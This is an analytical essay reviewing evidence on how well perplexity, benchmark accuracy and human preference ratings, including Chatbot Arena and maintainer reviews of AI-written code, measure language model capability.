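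How much this matters in practice depends on how closely losses on different texts move together. Ivanov computed perplexity on nine datasets, all newer than the models' training data, and grouped them into web text, code and miscellaneous. The three group averages correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main result was much the same whichever one he used. Correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. The group results are fairly good evidence that a test on code can substitute for a test on general English when ranking large general-purpose models. They provide little evidence about smaller communities of writers, because Ivanov grouped the texts by type and not by who wrote them.

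### Perplexity and human judges, from speech recognition to chatbots

Perplexity was already the standard measure of language models when their main use was in speech recognition. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Ueberla, 1994) explains that an acoustic model matches sounds to candidate words, but may be unable to distinguish "peach" from "teach". If the previous words were "He ate the", a language model can be used to choose "peach".

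Ueberla's list of what makes a speech recognition task hard provides good arguments both for and against perplexity. A task with 500 words that can appear in any order can be harder than one with 700 words and strict rules about their order. Perplexity captures this well because it measures how many words could plausibly come next. But 100 words that sound alike can also be harder to recognise than 200 that sound different, and perplexity takes no account of sound. When the spoken word is "peach", a language model improves perplexity equally by shifting the same amount of probability to it from "teach" or from "melon", but only the shift from "teach" corrects an error, because the acoustic model had already ruled out "melon".

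The best evidence that lower perplexity means better output comes from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), in which Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on social media conversations. Crowd workers chatted with several versions and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere. Each version's score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in scores between versions. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72%, compared with 86% for humans, and the team suggested that lowering perplexity further might close the gap.

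The models belonged to one family and were all trained to predict the next token, which were the favourable conditions that Theis and colleagues had described. Even so, the Meena team raised the score from 72% to 79% without lowering perplexity. They kept the same trained model but changed the method for choosing words and filtered out replies that repeated earlier ones.

Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) compared models trained for different objectives. The researchers started with GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as a reward to train GPT-3 further, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters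 preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, although the larger model predicted text much better.

While the model was learning from the contractors' example answers, its loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the data and then got worse. The researchers trained it for 16 passes because human ratings kept rising. The loss worsened as the ratings improved, even though it was measured on the kind of text that users wanted.

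In the InstructGPT study, raters still generally preferred the larger models among those with the same post-training. Together, the two studies suggest that lower loss goes with better output when everything after pretraining is held fixed, and that changes after pretraining can matter more than a difference of over a hundredfold in size.

### The 2026 exchange over perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki argued that perplexity was still a good measure of progress, even though developers were putting much more effort into post-training than in 2022. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the other techniques mostly harness it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of his figures for log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model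 that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

These models had perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14, which is equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely tokens on average. Perplexity fell by a fifth between OpenAI's first ChatGPT and a later model that produced new mathematics, and nobody could have predicted that change in ability from the numbers alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) includes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The article supports publishing the measure but calls it incomplete.

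Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss record, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was barely falling. When loss began falling faster in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The comparison is loose, since Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company and the loss record covers only OpenAI, but the mismatch still makes it harder to treat either curve as the rate of progress.

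One possible explanation, offered by METR researchers and also reported by Techkoll, is that models differ in how well they use additional output. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Loss doesn't measure this benefit because it is calculated on a fixed text, without the model writing anything. Pachocki notes that such reasoning does not lower perplexity.

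The shape of OpenAI's curve may also have more mundane explanations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat stretch reflects trouble with pretraining during a period when the company's products were improving quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be an artefact of the measurement, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 300 nats, its loss per token is 1.2 when the tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and 1.5 when it cuts it into 200, even though the predictions are equally good.

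Kaplan replied in December with a set of comparisons that don't depend on dates. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces them, with scores from Anthropic's version of a capability index:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the index are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so ranking them by loss puts them in the wrong order. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks. If the index is even roughly right, loss is a poor basis for choosing among finished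 products.

Kaplan picked these examples to make a point, so they can't show how large the effect is in general. Ivanov estimated that from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula of the type

$$\text{index} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

after adjusting the log-perplexities so that the choice of tokenizer made no difference. The coefficient $c$ is the improvement per year among models whose pretrained versions predict text equally well. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, and dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% in Ivanov's title.

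That leaves much of the variation in scores for perplexity to explain, and perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation. But release date stands for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better post-training, longer reasoning and any training aimed at the benchmarks. When Ivanov used only one developer's models, the estimate could shift considerably, though 52% was still within the margin of error. He is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

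### How far to trust a falling loss

The strongest argument for loss is that it still works as a measure of progress, whereas a benchmark stops working once models score close to 100%. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan, despite his objections, calls loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that loss still correlates strikingly well with perceived real-world performance, though he offers this as an impression, without measurements.

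A low loss is also stronger evidence that a model is capable than a high loss is that it isn't. A model can hardly predict text well that it really hasn't seen unless it has learned a great deal about such text, but a capable model can still have a high loss. One of Kaplan's objections to using loss as a limit on development is that a company could change its training methods or the format of the test so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The never-Z model is an extreme version of this. A large fall in loss on fresh text therefore probably means that the model has more knowledge to draw on, but a developer whose loss has stalled may still be improving its products quickly, as OpenAI was between 2023 and 2025.

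Comparisons between companies are much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so oaoage notes that only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Other companies are unlikely to have trained on this code, but outsiders can't check the result. Each company's code is also a narrow sample of human writing, produced by its own software engineers.

None of the figures in the 2026 exchange includes a judgement by a user. The capability indices combine benchmark results, so Ivanov's 6.9 points could include gains that no user would notice and omit obvious improvements in tone or clarity. Meena is still the best case of a measured link between loss and what people think of the output, but its raters were only asked whether short, casual replies were sensible and specific, not whether they were true or useful to them.

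## Whether higher benchmark accuracy means a more capable model

Benchmarks are closer than loss to what users care about, because a scoring rule checks whether the model's answer is right. But the choice of rule greatly affects how fast models seem to improve.

### How the scoring rule shapes the curve

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 20 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact match gives a point only when the whole answer is right, so the model's expected score is $p^{20}$. If we count wrong tokens instead, the expected number is $20(1-p)$.

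| Chance of getting a token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Suppose a benchmark counts a 20-token answer as correct only if every token is correct. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes six mistakes per answer on average, but on a test of 50 questions the model would probably score zero both before and after. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes fewer than two mistakes per answer, yet the score rises by about 70 percentage points, while loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010 nats per token. Steady progress on individual tokens can therefore produce benchmark scores that stay near zero for a long time and then rise suddenly.

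### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to such leaps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One of their examples, which Kearns recounts, was modular arithmetic. Smaller models seemed unable to do it at all, and accuracy began to climb suddenly once training compute passed about $10^{22}$ operations. This worried people concerned with AI safety, since a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

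In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring rules had produced many of these leaps. They used the same reasoning as the 20-token example and tested it on the GPT-3 family, which had supplied some of the best-known cases. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy jumped at the largest model sizes. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement became smooth. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest models got a few answers right.

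Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed there appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigned the highest probability to the right option and no credit otherwise. The researchers also produced apparent emergence themselves by changing how they scored an image classifier. Its performance improved gradually with size, but when they gave it a point only for getting every image in a set right, it seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

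Some sudden jumps in score remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam benchmarks, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, using the probability that models gave to the correct option. Scores still began to improve only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On additions longer than those they had trained on, the models fell into separate clusters of better and worse performers, even under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that some reported cases of emergence were mirages, not that emergence was impossible. A jump in exact-match accuracy is weak evidence that a model has changed suddenly,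 so anyone claiming a sudden change should check whether the jump remains under a continuous measure.

The smooth curve is not necessarily the better guide for users. For example, a translator might correct a model's draft sentences, while an office worker pastes a 20-token command into a computer and can't tell whether it is right. When $p$ goes from 0.50 to 0.80, the translator has six fewer words to fix in each sentence, but the office worker's commands still almost always fail. When $p$ goes from 0.90 to 0.99, the translator saves fewer than two corrections per sentence, but the office worker's success rate rises from 12% to 82%. If both used every version of the model, they would disagree about when it got better, because the error count is the better metric for the translator's work and exact match is the better metric for the office worker's.

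A third user, a programmer who can test each command automatically, loses little when an attempt fails. If attempts are independent, the programmer would need on average about 87 tries per working command at $p = 0.80$, eight at 0.90 and just over one at 0.99. The model may become worth using for the programmer well before the office worker should trust it.

Counting wrong tokens can also give credit that nobody would want to give. If the total on an invoice should be 9,134 and the model writes 1,134, only one digit is wrong, but the customer pays 8,000 too little. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance on a word-unscrambling task improved steadily with scale, then levelled off, and was not closely correlated with exact match. The paper describes exact match as probably what people ultimately care about. Schaeffer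 and colleagues accepted that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds.

### How well loss and compute predict benchmark scores

If benchmark scores rose in a regular way as loss fell, researchers could use small models to forecast what large ones can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores follow such a pattern. They plotted scores against loss for each of 46 tasks, using results published by Gadre and colleagues, and sorted the plots into six types. A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. They gave no numerical cut-off for "close", so another team might classify borderline tasks differently.

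Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable, meaning that a straight-line forecast would have worked. On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, had no visible trend, or shot up after a flat stretch. Better language models do better on more than 39% of these tasks, because they improve a great deal on the tasks where scores shoot up, and noisy scores can also rise.

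Small changes in set-up could also alter the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large datasets, C4 and RedPajama. For each benchmark, the models and their answers stayed the same, and only the data used to measure loss changed. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose the most sensible continuation of a text, both groups of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better at any given loss. On CoQA, which consists of questions about a passage, the same switch reversed which training data looked better.

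Lourie and colleagues then looked at ten tasks that Magnusson and colleagues had also used. On CommonsenseQA, one team's scores changed direction, while the other's followed a clean trend. The teams had used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's scores seemed to have no trend only because its models covered a narrow range of losses. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task, SIQA, because a version of the testing software had contained the wrong answers. They acknowledge that better methods may eventually make such forecasts reliable.

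Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, gave a more optimistic account a few months later. This team, at Apple, left out loss and predicted accuracy directly from training compute $C$. Writing $Q$ for accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero, they fitted

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

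to each of twelve popular benchmarks. The 20-token example suggests why this might work. If $Q = p^{20}$, then $-\ln Q$ is 20 times $-\ln p$, which is the loss on an answer token, so a power law for that loss gives a power law of the same form for $-\ln Q$.

They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the error was largest. These forecasts were good, but the conditions were favourable. Every model had the same design and the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. The team also excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from the fits, and a sudden leap in accuracy would begin in that range.

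The two results are compatible. A developer who keeps the training recipe fixed can often forecast scores on benchmarks that change smoothly with scale, but that doesn't help an outsider compare models from different companies. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarizes this research similarly, finding that a careful choice of metric removes some but not all of the irregularity, and that loss corresponds well to capability as long as developers don't change the pretraining data.

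Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, a pattern called "inverse scaling". It attracted much attention in 2022 and 2023, when a public contest collected eleven such tasks. Google researchers later tested models of up to 540 billion parameters, larger than those in the contest, and found a steady decline on only four of the eleven. On six, scores fell and then recovered as models grew, which is known as U-shaped scaling. These tasks are now mainly a warning about extrapolation, because the trend in smaller models often failed to hold in larger ones.

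### What benchmark builders check

A predictable score is only useful if the benchmark measures the ability in its name. The review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues is the largest check on whether benchmark builders give reasons to believe it does. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts matched a search for "benchmark" together with "language model" or "LLM". A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 human experts read those, chose 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between the review's counts mean little.

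About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but their choice of questions was often weaker. Around 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and only 17% used random sampling for any of their questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it poorly predicts how well the model handles larger, messier numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

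Exact match was the most common scoring rule. About 81% of the benchmarks used it for at least some questions, and 41% used nothing else. The office worker's standard is therefore far more common among them than the translator's.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and only 53% presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Leaving out uncertainty matters because many benchmarks have few questions. If a model scores 80% on 250 questions, the margin of error is about five points either way, so another model's three-point lead could easily be due to chance.

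The review makes eight recommendations to benchmark builders. They should define the ability they want to measure, avoid testing other skills along with it, and choose questions that represent the whole range of the task. They should disclose the limits of any material they reuse and check whether models have already seen the questions in training. After testing, they should report uncertainty, study the models' mistakes, and explain why the benchmark is a fair measure of the ability.

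Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, partly because its builders wrote new questions and gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not hide good reasoning. But models have done significantly worse on fresh questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data. Some of the rise in GSM8K scores over the years therefore did not come from better mathematical ability. The review covers only conference papers, so it omits benchmarks that companies publish themselves. Also, an omission in a paper doesn't prove that its benchmark is bad.

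### Whether the scores reflect one general ability

Problems with individual benchmarks would matter less if many benchmarks together revealed what a model can do. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns examined two existing ways of inferring models' abilities from a table of scores and proposed a third. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, including logic puzzles, date calculations and detecting sarcasm. All the scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested models anyone could download.

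Psychologists' usual method is a latent factor model:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of a model's scores, $f$ is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, $L$ is how much each ability contributes to each task, and $e$ is the effect of anything peculiar to a task, such as confusing instructions. A program estimates the $L$ and $f$ that best explain why some scores rise and fall together.

Computer scientists have developed an alternative called observational scaling laws, which predict a model's score on a new task from its scores on old ones. The method first compresses the old scores by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. These sums replace model size in a scaling law. The method has no equivalent of $e$, so the quirks of particular tasks affect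 its estimates of ability.

Neither method used information about model size, but Kearns found that both produced a dominant dimension related to it. In the latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. The first principal component always captured at least 73% of the variation in scores, and in a typical run, size accounted for 53% of the differences between models on that component.

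A factor analysis of vocabulary, running speed and shoe size in children aged five to fifteen would find one large "general" factor that mostly reflected age, because all three increase as children get older. The general factor in the leaderboard's scores may similarly reflect model size, since its models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters and larger ones tended to do better at nearly everything.

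Kearns's structured capabilities model includes size as a known influence on each ability:

$$f = w \ln n + \text{remainder}$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters and $w$ says how strongly size affects each ability. He also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for random guessing and levels off at 100%. With both changes, the dominant factor gave way to three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They corresponded roughly to simple lookup and parsing, reasoning with some feel for meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

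He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but his results only partly support this. A version of his statistical model with the S-shaped curve but no information about size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the separation of size from ability, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve the statistical model on two standard measures that balance accuracy against complexity. The structured model also predicted unseen tasks with a smaller average error than observational scaling laws did (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

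Size also leaves much of the correlation between tasks unexplained. The average correlation was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Some of the remaining correlation could still come from scale, because models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of data.

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the correlations between benchmark scores are evidence of a general ability. Psychologists argue similarly about people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on very different ones. The pattern in AI models is, if anything, stronger. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90%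 for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40–60% for people. The figure was only 64% for the reasoning models released from September 2024, but that result is based on four models and a slightly different set of benchmarks.

Krakauer separates the claim that scores correlate in the results from the claim that a single capacity inside the models causes the correlation. The two are easy to confuse, but shared training data, or a general tendency for newer models to be better at everything, would produce the same results without any such capacity.

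Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a test similar to Kearns's on more recent models, using July 2026 scores on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Zhu adjusted for release date instead of model size, because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. Among the 96 model versions with complete scores, this adjustment reduced the largest factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true fall could be zero, and one factor remains dominant even at the lower share.

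Zhu also tried to predict each work-related benchmark from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in scores. A three-factor description explained slightly more, 81%, but did worse than the average under a different family of statistical methods. A single index therefore contains most of the information in these benchmarks, though probably not all of it.

The reply holds up fairly well against this evidence. Making a model larger is one way to make it more able, just as a fifteen-year-old really does read better than a five-year-old, so size and ability aren't rival explanations. The correlations can't show whether scaling raises one ability or many separate abilities at once. This hardly matters when comparing this year's models with those of three years ago, since the newer ones do better on almost everything in either case. It matters more to a buyer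 choosing between two models released in the same month, because much of the general trend cancels out and the differences between particular tasks count for more. Zhu therefore recommends comparing models within one release period and reporting the benchmarks separately.

The correlations also cover only the kinds of task that people have made into benchmarks. Saxon and colleagues doubt that even a large collection of scores can describe a model's broader capabilities. They cite Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which promised a passenger a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian court held the airline to the promise. The chatbot presumably ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which were then near the top of most general benchmarks. Saxon and colleagues doubt that any of those scores could have predicted the mistake, but a test the airline built from its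 own rules might have caught it.

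## Whether benchmark scores agree with people's judgements of the output

Developers can also ask people directly which outputs are better. Marks out of ten are hard to compare because people use the scale differently, so in many studies participants see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The best-known collection of these preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect the result.

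### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and predicts

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The site then rescales them to resemble Elo ratings, the kind chess players use, for which

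$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

If two models' ratings differ by 100 points, voters should prefer the higher-rated one about 64% of the time, leaving ties aside ($1/(1+10^{-0.25}) \approx 0.64$). A gap of 200 points gives 76%.

Chatbot Arena first used the Elo method, which updates the ratings after every vote. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains that those ratings depended strongly on the order of the votes. The Bradley–Terry method avoids this problem by fitting all the votes together.

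Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so if every model improved equally, no rating would have to change. A high rating shows that voters preferred a model's answers to the alternatives, not that the answers were good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have risen, which would lower an unchanged model's marks out of ten over the years. Rising standards should affect comparisons less, because the same person judges both answers at the same moment.

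The formula also assumes that the votes are a fair sample, that a chain of comparisons connects all the models, and that preferences are transitive, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. It can't represent a case where C beats A, which could happen if voters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its friendliness. A 64% win rate also doesn't show whether all voters lean slightly towards A or whether one group nearly always prefers A and another prefers B.

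### Benchmarks and votes compared

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of benchmark scores with human preferences. The researchers collected scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks for four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They then paid 2,104 people to compare each version's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged these ratings into 55 human scores for each model, covering topics such as factual questions, writing and code.

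Scores on most benchmarks rose and fell with the human scores. The benchmarks that followed human scores most closely included HellaSwag, the science questions of ARC, and the nutrition and sociology sections of MMLU. Human scores for safety and for two kinds of adversarial prompt, which try to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, fell as most benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety evaluations were poor. Human scores for open question answering and for language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, were unrelated to most benchmark scores.

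Four models are too few to support much of this. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one in ten will be stronger than 0.9, whether positive or negative. Among 160 unrelated benchmarks, about 16 would correlate that strongly with any given human score by chance. Every human score would therefore probably have correlated with some benchmark anyway, a result that Schaeffer and colleagues thought promising. They also found that three underlying dimensions were enough to describe all the correlations, but this is true of any four models, because four points can't vary in more than three independent directions.

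The models also came from one family and differed mainly in size. Measures that grow with size will correlate with each other, so even the electricity each model used per answer would probably have predicted the human scores. The team used benchmark scores from three of the models to predict people's ratings of the fourth fairly well, but cautioned that this might not generalize to other models. The study is reasonable evidence that people prefer larger models within a family on most topics, but it doesn't show that a benchmark can rank models from different companies.

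Comparisons of more varied models have found a weaker link. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the average scores of 106 models on English-language Arena conversations correlated at 0.66 with an index of seven benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore account for about 44% of the variation in the models' averages. Differences between models, in turn, explained only 9% of the variation in scores from one answer to the next.

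How closely benchmark scores agree with people's judgements depends heavily on the benchmark. *RSI Arena* (2026) compared human ratings of ten models with their benchmark results and found a correlation of 0.73 overall. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, in which an AI judge rates chat answers, and 0.77 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For two mathematics competitions it was 0.10 and −0.30. With only ten models, correlations weaker than about 0.65 in either direction can't be distinguished from chance, so the true correlations for mathematics could be moderately positive or negative. The mathematics correlations may be low because a model can improve its benchmark score by reasoning at length before giving a short final answer, while the people rating it see only that answer.

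AI judges don't always agree with people, however. In the anchor-selection study, AI judges ranked models by comparing each of them with a fixed opponent. On average, these rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's human ranking, which means they put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Benchmark scores may also differ from voters' preferences because a benchmark tests something that voters rarely ask for. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) inferred eight skills from benchmark results and compared them with the Arena ratings of 13 models. The average of the eight correlated with the ratings, but some individual skills correlated much less than others. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of prompts on Arena and doubts that voters are insensitive to those skills. The language of the benchmark also matters. In *Instructing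 Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Basque benchmarks correlated above 0.80 with the preferences of people comparing models in Basque, especially when the questions were written in Basque rather than translated from English. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average.

### Ratings of quality and the wish to continue

People's judgements don't always agree with one another either. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had 189 crowd workers chat with four models about everyday situations and rate each reply for several qualities. The models are long obsolete, but the study measured separately qualities that a single vote combines. Two of the models were OpenAI's Davinci, which had only learned to predict text, and TextDavinci, a version trained to follow instructions.

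| | TextDavinci | Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that made sense | 94% | 89% |
| Replies specific to what the user had said | 83% | 92% |
| Replies showing empathy or social understanding | 37% | 24% |
| Interesting replies | 36% | 27% |
| Replies that did not put the user off talking again | 91% | 91% |

TextDavinci scored higher than Davinci on most qualities, but people were equally inclined to keep talking to either model. Lee and colleagues suspect this was because Davinci's replies were more specific. When they sent each model "I have a cat" five times, Davinci replied differently each time, once with "This sentence is false," while TextDavinci asked for the cat's name every time.

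The tie isn't conclusive. After the conversation ended, people also rated how much they would like to talk to the chatbot again. TextDavinci averaged 4.09 out of 5 and Davinci 3.80, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, someone adding up the qualities would have expected a clear preference for TextDavinci on every measure.

A separate experiment with crosswords found that people can misjudge how much a model helps them. Users rated TextDavinci as much more helpful than the other three models, but they got significantly more letters right with it on only one of five puzzles. On another puzzle, people did worse with TextDavinci and with a smaller model also trained to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues suggest that these two models' fluent, confident mistakes persuaded people.

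### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Expert users can notice faults that automatic tests and casual readers miss. In software, the experts are often maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared program. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model solves one if its change passes automatic tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

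Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

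METR's evidence on the rate of progress is much weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with no difference. The study used models released up to late 2025 and gave them one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after criticism. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

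The software company Cognition has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and listed the faults that would make them reject a solution. One task asked for a function that prints warnings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines directly to the screen. The warning looks the same to a user, but if someone later changes where the function sends its output, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the solution.

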